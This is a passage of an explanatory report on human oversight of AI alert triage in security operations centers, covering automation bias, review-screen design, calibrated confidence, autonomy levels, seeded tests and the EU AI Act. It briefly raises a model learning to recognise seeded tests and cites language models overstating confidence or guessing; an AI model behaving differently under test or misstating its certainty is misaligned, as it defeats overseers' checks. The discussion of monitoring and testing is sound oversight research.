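Lee and See cite research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they found it was imperfect. If a manager introduces a tool by promising that it never misses an attack, its users may therefore trust it too much at first and too little after the first visible failure.

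An analyst can under-trust a tool's alarms while over-trusting its "safe" verdicts. Both habits shorten the queue, so a manager who measures only how fast analysts close cases might mistake them for efficiency.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade applies to analysts too. Many of them learned their skills by working through routine alerts, so if AI takes over this work, new analysts may never gain those skills.

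There is little direct evidence of either in SOCs. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 88% said it had made their job more satisfying. Satisfaction was about the same whether people felt AI had helped or hindered their skills, so a satisfied team may still be losing skills. The survey was run by a vendor, and it measured what people believed about their skills rather than the skills themselves.

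In the same survey, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but the survey did not test whether they could. Analysts who overlook errors have no reason to doubt their ability to spot them, so this confidence is weak evidence of skill.

Some practitioners already worry about losing practice. One respondent to the SANS survey said they treat AI as a "digital intern" and check its work, because a team that stops using its skills won't have them when the AI fails. Many of the Reddit posters expected AI to reduce repetitive entry-level work. In the Swimlane survey, 47% expected the profession to become harder to enter, mostly because employers would demand more of beginners.

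The strongest measurement still comes from the study of clinicians looking for tumours, but alert triage is too different to assume a decline of the same size in a SOC.

The university study can't settle the question either, because it gave the Companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience and did not test their unaided skill before and after. One analyst said the time saved on routine steps allowed a deeper analysis of each ticket, so AI may build some skills while others fade. Beginners may be at greater risk. An experienced analyst thought to ask where the Companion's invented address had come from, but someone who had never traced an address by hand might not have known to ask.

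## What the reviewer is shown, and when

A review screen can encourage people to question the AI's verdict or to accept it, depending on what it shows and whether reviewers see the verdict before or after making up their own minds. Most experiments on these choices used ordinary tasks such as planning meals, solving mazes or judging exam answers. Only two small studies of screen design described here had people triage security alerts, so much of the evidence SOCs can use comes from other settings.

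### Judging the case before seeing the verdict

A reviewer who reads "safe" first may look only for reasons to agree. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision and makes the reviewer think the case through. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

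They then tested the idea with AI advice. The 199 online workers in their analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some people worked without AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others met one of three extra steps:

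- They gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They had to click a button to see it.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that the steps also led people to reject some good advice, lowering accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This loss nearly cancelled out the gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

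The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Answering first may also make people cling to their own answer, as the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' datasets did. An analyst who has just called an email harmless might dismiss a correct "malicious" verdict from the AI. But answering first also gives the SOC a label that the analyst can't have copied from the AI.

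People caught fewer of the system's mistakes the more they liked and trusted it. An organisation that chooses a review screen by asking analysts which one they prefer may therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

### Explanations

In many experiments, explanations have not helped people reject wrong verdicts, even though bad reasons should make a wrong verdict easier to spot. People often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says.

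Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. By their account, an explanation helps only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. A written explanation for a question about a text doesn't help, in their example, because it takes about as much effort to read as the text itself.

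In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where an explanation saved more effort, people accepted less wrong advice when they had one. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Unlike mazes, many security alerts don't have a clear solution that anyone can verify.

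The same reasoning still suggests showing analysts a link to the relevant log entry rather than a paragraph assuring them that a login fits the employee's normal pattern. They can check the link in seconds, but to check the paragraph they have to open the same logs the AI used. Analysts in the university SOC used the Companion more after it began attaching screenshots of its sources, though that doesn't show they caught more errors.

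When people can't check an answer, a fluent argument may mainly persuade them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked high school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

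| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, although the increase for wrong answers was small. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of four or seven points could easily be chance. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in this table the full reasoning raised acceptance only of correct answers.

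People shown the one-sided argument rated it helpful in 83% of cases, more often than for any other explanation, yet they accepted the most wrong answers. As with the meals, users' opinions poorly predicted which design protected them.

The closest security evidence comes from *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026). Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person handled four alerts with each of four displays. One display showed a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the AI's recommendation. For example, the AI would have given an alert lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

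| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The counterfactual took only a few extra seconds but required much more mental effort. We don't know whether it made people better at spotting wrong advice, because the study does not report results for wrong advice separately or how often the AI was right. If the AI was usually right, a display could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to agree. No group worked without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports better "trust calibration" with some displays, but the questionnaire measured how much people trusted the AI, not whether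 that trust was deserved.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also present the evidence for and against each possible conclusion without giving a verdict, and let the person decide. Miller proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in 2023. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups it with cognitive forcing because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

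If the software shows evidence without a verdict, the reviewer has no "safe" label to copy. But the reviewer must then make a full judgement even in easy cases, and can't simply adopt the AI's answer when the AI is more accurate. The software can also still influence the decision through the evidence it selects.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried this format with network alerts in *ContextBuddy*. Their assistant, also called ContextBuddy, learns which information analysts consulted in past investigations and suggests what to look at for a new alert. The researchers trained it on simulated analysts because they had no records from real ones.

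Thirteen people then used it, only one of whom had experience with intrusion detection systems. They assigned each alert to one of six types, including harmless traffic, password guessing and hidden cryptocurrency mining. The screen compared the alert's measurements with those of past alerts and charted how strongly each measurement counted for or against each type. It did not recommend an answer. Everyone judged four alerts in each of three conditions:

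| Information on screen | Correct answers | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 187 |
| Only what ContextBuddy selected | 87% | 142 |
| ContextBuddy's selection, which people could change | 65% | 183 |

ContextBuddy alone was right on 75% of the alerts, so people using its selection did better than either people or the software alone. This result is unusual, but it rests on only 52 answers per condition. Of the 11 additional correct answers in the second condition, seven came from one kind of alert, a false alarm that was hard for the classifier to identify. Seven of the 13 people recognised these false alarms with the selection, and none did with everything on screen.

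The experiment can't show whether leaving out the recommendation helped, because nobody received one. Even the first condition seems to have included the charts of evidence for and against, so the conditions differed mainly in how much information they showed. The more useful lesson for a SOC may be that a shorter, well-chosen screen helps beginners. The third condition always came last, so tiredness may partly explain its poor result. People also sometimes found that the full and selected information pointed to different answers. Singh and colleagues want to stop users from following small differences in the strength of the AI's evidence, which would make the charts a recommendation again.

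The last row of Palod and colleagues' table covers an intermediate format, which gives arguments on both sides but still shows the AI's answer. They say in their abstract that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, its sensitivity score (d′) was about 0.54, compared with about 0.57 for the full reasoning and 0.16 for the answer alone. The difference was that people accepted fewer answers overall with the two-sided format than with the full reasoning. That would be valuable where accepting a wrong "safe" verdict is much worse than doubting a right one.

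### Confidence and the cost of an error

A confidence display is supposed to direct the reviewer's effort to the verdicts most likely to be wrong. This requires the stated confidence to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the alerts a model rates as 30% likely to be attacks really are attacks.

Confidence scores need to be lower for wrong verdicts as well as calibrated. If 95% of cleared emails are harmless, a model that attaches "95% confident" to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but the analyst can't tell which to open. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people could not tell right from wrong answers that had similar scores. Buçinca and colleagues' participants who were also shown the AI's confidence when it was uncertain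 did not do significantly better than those who saw only its explanation.

What an analyst should do about a probability also depends on the cost of each mistake, as with the 20% threshold that the scoring set in Bono's trial. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing a calibrated probability with a recommendation to investigate whenever it reaches this threshold:

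threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1/11, or about 9%, chance that it is an attack. At 15%, closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, while investigating it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the analyst should investigate. At 5%, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.95, so closing is better. Many people would find "15% likely to be an attack" reassuring, which is a good reason to show the threshold next to the probability.

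The rule fails if the probability is wrong. Suppose a model gives each alert in a group a 5% probability of being an attack, but 20% of them are attacks. Closing 100 of them costs 200 and investigating them costs 80, but following the rule means closing them all.

A change in the base rate can also make a model's scores inaccurate. If half the cases used to calibrate the model were attacks, a score of 50% means the evidence favours neither side. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence implies a 1% chance of an attack.

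Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their proposal on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, with two simple detection models. They represented analysts by fixed rules:

| Simulated analyst investigates at | Misses, first model | False alarms, first model | Misses, second model | False alarms, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% raw confidence | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| 70% raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
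| 9% calibrated probability | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The simulation had no human participants, so it gives no evidence that a different display would change what analysts do. The paper describes a study with 40 participants, but the researchers had only planned it. The third rule also combines calibration with a far lower threshold, and the lower threshold alone would have prevented many of the misses. An additional safety rule sends uncertain alerts, those between 45% and 55%, for investigation, but it has no effect in this test because they are all already above the 9% threshold.

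When the AI is a language model, its confidence may be only a phrase it has written. Palod and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues in which language models often overstated their confidence when asked for it, particularly on specialised subjects. A SOC should treat "high confidence" in a model's report as a claim to check against past results.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, measures this as:

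guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + unanswered questions)

The company calls this the "hallucination rate". At the start of November 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the time, with 68% of answers correct, but its published scores imply that it guessed on roughly 70% of the other questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but those tests used an older set of questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

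*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, but a SOC can't tell from a high accuracy rank whether a model will say when it doesn't know. Many tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

All these rates come from factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, not from security cases. A model given the relevant logs may guess less, or it may infer too much from them. A SOC needs to measure how often its own model gives a firm verdict on an alert when the evidence doesn't support one.

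### Where extra effort is worth its cost

Measures that make reviewers think harder also slow them down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

Singh and colleagues warn that delaying a recommendation may lead experienced analysts who already distrust AI to rely on it too little. That is plausible, but their study had only one experienced participant and did not test delays. Palod and colleagues' results weakly support this concern. People who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the AI's answer, but 62% when they also saw arguments on both sides. There were probably few such cases, since the researchers had chosen people who were unlikely to know the solutions.

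The effect of the extra step also depends on which verdicts it applies to. Suppose the effects of the meal experiment carried over to Bono's phishing trial, so that analysts caught 19 percentage points more of the threats the agent had cleared but confirmed 5 points fewer of those it had flagged. If the agent flags 80% of threats, recall would stay at about 81% with the step applied to every verdict, but would rise to about 85% with it applied only to cleared emails. Among 1,000 reported emails, 200 of them malicious, analysts would then catch about eight more threats but raise about 38 more false alarms. A 30-second wait on each of the 800 cleared emails could also take up to seven hours of their time.

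Airport screeners already reject many correct alarms, so making them doubt each alarm could do more harm than good. Extra steps seem better suited to cases the system clears, provided that someone reviews them.

The benefit may also fade. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of use. An analyst with a long queue might learn to enter "harmless" every time to reveal the verdict, or spend each 30-second wait reading messages. If the step appeared only on selected cases, analysts would lose less time and might take it seriously for longer, but these experiments did not test that.

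## Deciding what people check, and testing whether they catch errors

Many security operations centers (SOCs) have little time for extra checks. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because analysts were overloaded. Lack of time, rather than a deliberate choice, already limits what such teams check.

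### How much to leave to the AI

Mohsin and colleagues propose making the choice deliberately by giving each task a level of autonomy. They took the idea from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Investigate and respond by hand | About 0 |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Make every decision | 0.2 to 0.4 |
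| 2 | Prepares a response, such as cutting off an infected server | Approve or reject it | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 3 | Acts by itself on defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails | Supervise, and step in when the AI reports doubt or something new | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 4 | Handles almost everything, including recovery | Set policy and audit decisions | 0.9 to 1.0 |

They calculate autonomy from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust in the AI T, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights λ₁ and λ₂:

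A = 1 − (λ₁ × C + λ₂ × R) × (1 − T)

Suppose both weights are 0.5. Blocking an internet address already known to be malicious might score 0.2 for both complexity and risk and 0.9 for trust, so A is 0.98. Investigating an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw might score 0.9 for both complexity and risk and 0.2 for trust, so A is 0.28. Both results fall within the ranges Mohsin and colleagues suggest for these tasks.

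The formula's weakness is that trust can cancel out risk. Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust from how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. With equal weights, a tool that explains everything and never expresses doubt, but scores only 0.5 for performance, gets a trust score of 0.83. Its autonomy for investigating the unknown flaw then rises from 0.28 to 0.85, although the task is just as dangerous. A SOC would do better to base trust on measured error rates and cap autonomy for its riskiest tasks.

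Giving each task a single level can also hide a difference between verdicts. Microsoft's email agent works at roughly level 3 when it clears an email, because it closes the alert itself, but at level 1 when it flags one. It therefore has more autonomy when it clears emails, which is when people are less likely to notice a mistake.

Level 3 depends on the AI passing doubtful cases to a person, as in the safety rule that Chowdhury and Tanvir proposed. This works only if the AI's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. If it misses 100 attacks and marks only 30 of them as doubtful, the other 70 will go undetected even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

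### How AI agents come to dismiss attacks

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) examined how AI agents investigate alerts before dismissing them. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, an agent running on GPT-4.1 could search the logs and then had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

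In a comparison of five common ways of organising such an agent, the simplest performed best. With this design, the agent made a single pass with up to three searches, and it still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). With the worst design, the agent wrote and answered questions to check its own decision, and it missed 70.2%.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. One agent, which used each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned some. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Across all five approaches, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so dismissing the same number of alerts at random would have missed about as many. The other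 391 misses came after searches that returned records, so empty searches are only part of the explanation.

Agents that reviewed their own decisions usually made them worse. One corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 right decisions to wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong ones. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though people might never look at a dismissed alert again.

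Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these problems. One agent, the Strategist, decides what to search for and proposes a verdict with supporting evidence. Ordinary software runs the searches and records every result. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence unless it helps establish a harmless explanation. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and missing information. A third agent, the Judge, makes the decision or requests another round of searches. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

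AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. The published figures imply that it sent about 95 more alerts than the single-pass agent, and that 84 of these were attacks.

The reduction in misses seems to come from how the Strategist gathers and interprets evidence, and probably not from the debate between agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them false alarms, so the reviewing agents did save analysts some work.

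The attacks in the main test were also unusually alike. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, though nobody could have known that in advance. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the attacker gained greater control of a computer. It did better on a second recording with more varied attacks, catching 19 of 20. The study had no human analysts, so it can't show how many of the escalated attacks people would have recognised.

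### Auditing a random sample of cleared cases

Of the 1,017 alerts that AIDA dismissed, 99.3% were harmless. Tsegai and colleagues could calculate this because they had a label for every alert. A working SOC lacks these labels, but it can estimate the figure by having someone investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict.

A sample with no threats in it still leaves room for some among the cases nobody checked. If a share q of all cleared cases are threats, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

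(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small values of q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

q ≈ 3/n

If 300 sampled cases contain no threats, the SOC can be 95% confident that threats make up no more than about 1% of cleared cases. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the upper bound at about 3/n for a sample of n cases with no threats. If the sample contains one threat, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

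A bound of 1% on the share of cleared cases that are threats can still leave the share of threats that the AI misses almost unknown. Suppose the AI has cleared 100,000 alerts and correctly flagged 50 attacks. If people check a sample of 300 cleared alerts and find no attacks, the AI could still have missed none or 1,000, so its recall could be anywhere from less than 5% to 100%.

Sampling dismissed alerts works reasonably well when threats are common. A random sample of 300 of AIDA's dismissed alerts would contain two attacks on average, with only about a 9% chance of containing none. But in the large SOC where one alert in 10,000 is linked to a real attack, 100,000 alerts contain about ten attacks. If the AI misses five of them, a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts has a 1.5% chance of including at least one. The SOC would need to investigate about 45,000 dismissed alerts to raise that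 chance to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every threat. If auditors recognise only half, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of 2% instead of 1%. A SOC can find more missed threats by also auditing the dismissals most likely to be wrong, such as those that followed empty searches, but it should count these separately from the random sample. Random audits help find common mistakes that nobody expected. A SOC needs seeded tests, in which it places known threats among the real cases, to learn how well people and software detect rare attacks.

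### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have used seeded tests for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual and then learns whether the image contained a fictional threat. The airport records each screener's hit rate, the share of these threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

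The system also trains screeners on the job. People miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call something a threat. Fictional threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

Both uses depend on the images looking real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, after the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the images. In some, the software had put the threat in a physically impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic,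 compared with 8% of the images of bags.

Unrealistic images are usually easier to catch, so the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. The greater danger is that screeners learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a bomb.

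Hit rates are more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on fictional threats also do better on a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more threats inside cluttered bags, while keeping some in trays so that screeners keep checking trays too. An airport can also prepare complete images in advance and remove the bad ones, but only where screeners can't see that the bag on the belt doesn't match the image.

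### Seeded tests in a SOC

Convincing fakes would be harder to make for a SOC than for X-ray screening, because a screener judges one image, whereas an analyst can search for what happened before and after an alert. If someone inserts only the alert, the analyst will find no related records. An experienced analyst may then recognise the test, and an AI agent like those Tsegai and colleagues studied may dismiss the alert because the records are missing.

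*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce the missing evidence. The researchers, who work for Amazon Web Services, started with 129 patterns from real incidents. For each one, their software built a similar cloud system and carried out the attack from a separate account, so the system produced genuine logs. A language model varied details such as names, places and timing. Security engineers reviewed the variations and rejected about 15% because they were unrealistic or contained too little evidence. The final set had 794 cases, 319 of which were harmless activity that looked suspicious.

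Amazon's AI agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. The researchers say experienced analysts detect about 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss about 70% to 80% of harmless cases, but these figures come from SOC operational data rather than the same 794 cases, so they don't show that the agent is better. Begimher and colleagues built the cases to evaluate AI agents. To test its reviewers, a SOC would have to adapt such cases to its own computers and users and put them in the live queue.

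The SOC could insert test attacks at two points. Attacks inserted before the AI's review test the whole system. Attacks inserted afterwards with a wrong "safe" verdict, like the planted emails in Microsoft's trial, test whether reviewers will overrule the AI. The SOC needs both, because if the AI catches every attack inserted before its review, the reviewers are never tested on whether they would catch a miss.

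Some of the tests should be harmless cases, or analysts could score well by calling everything malicious. To avoid a repeat of Kenwood, someone has to know which cases are tests and be able to tell everyone involved before an analyst shuts down a real server. The SOC should remove the tests from its incident statistics and from the feedback it uses to retrain the model, because the model might otherwise learn to recognise tests.

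Seeded tests need far fewer cases than random audits. By the rule of three, a team that catches all of 60 seeded attacks probably misses no more than about 5% of similar ones. Results for one person are much less certain. If an analyst catches 16 of 20, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points, too wide to rank colleagues fairly. Seeded tests of any size can't show how a team would handle a kind of attack that nobody thought to include.

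### Whether a second reviewer helps

If seeded tests show that reviewers miss too many errors, one remedy is to add another person. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested this with student volunteers, and *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* gives the details. In the same kind of simulated flight that Skitka et al. had used in earlier work, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants could detect these errors from instruments they knew to be accurate.

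Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but not necessarily a smaller one.

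The two people in each pair were hardly independent, however. Both watched the same screen, only one could respond, and the other also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A SOC gets a better second opinion if the second analyst doesn't see the first one's conclusion, though both may still find the same cases difficult.

The benefit also depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose two analysts each catch 54% of wrongly cleared emails, as in Microsoft's trial, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch 79% if either can reopen a case, but only 29% if both have to agree.

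AI agents show the same trade-off. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, the best of five approaches escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts and about one harmless alert. Sending analysts every alert that any of the five escalated would have raised those numbers to 199 attack alerts and 143 harmless ones. An approach that took a majority vote among three investigations caught only 103 attacks.

For a possible face match, requiring two reviewers to agree makes more sense because the main danger is a false alarm. Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones when they saw the label "same person". Two such reviewers, if their errors were independent, would both accept about 6% of false matches and 52% of true ones. The protection would be weaker if the same look-alikes fooled both reviewers.

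### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a version of this rule. Article 14, published in its amended form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

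Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for an unknown person's face in a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be (Springlex, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, 2024).

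The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt police work, where false matches have led to the best-known wrongful arrests.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement. The date for AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

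Many SOC tools may not come under Article 14. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. Such a tool could still count as high-risk for another reason.

### Whether a required check is a real check

A law can require human oversight without ensuring that the person overseeing the system catches any errors. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable.

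In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a related criticism of Article 14, which explicitly requires only awareness of automation bias. A provider might therefore add a warning to the manual and consider the duty fulfilled. The article also places the duty on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, while the organisation using the system controls workload, staffing and training. They argue that the Act should be read as requiring both to take effective measures, but its text doesn't state this clearly.

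In the experiment with crews, students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. A warning of the kind Article 14 suggests may therefore help people question a false match, but do little to help them catch a wrong all-clear.

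The duty is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision can't prove automation bias, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. Proof usually requires many decisions for which the right answers are known. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, for example to see whether reviewers approved cases too quickly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise concludes that defining when oversight is effective remains difficult.

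Too much emphasis on automation bias could lead people to make the opposite error of rejecting good advice from an algorithm. The Act does not mention this tendency, so a provider might encourage reviewers to overrule the AI as a precaution.

There is still a good case for keeping these rules. Without them, an organisation could act on a match immediately, and nobody would have the authority or the duty to stop it. A court can also examine a required check that went wrong, as in the Kentucky lawsuit over a face match.

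European data protection law restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this restriction can apply when a decision depends decisively on an automated result, even if a person has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions in this sense.

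Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", though probably too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Testing would be more affordable for a police force or an airport that already runs seeded tests. Its records would contain many decisions with known right answers, evidence that Laux and Ruschemeier find a court lacks when it has only one disputed case.
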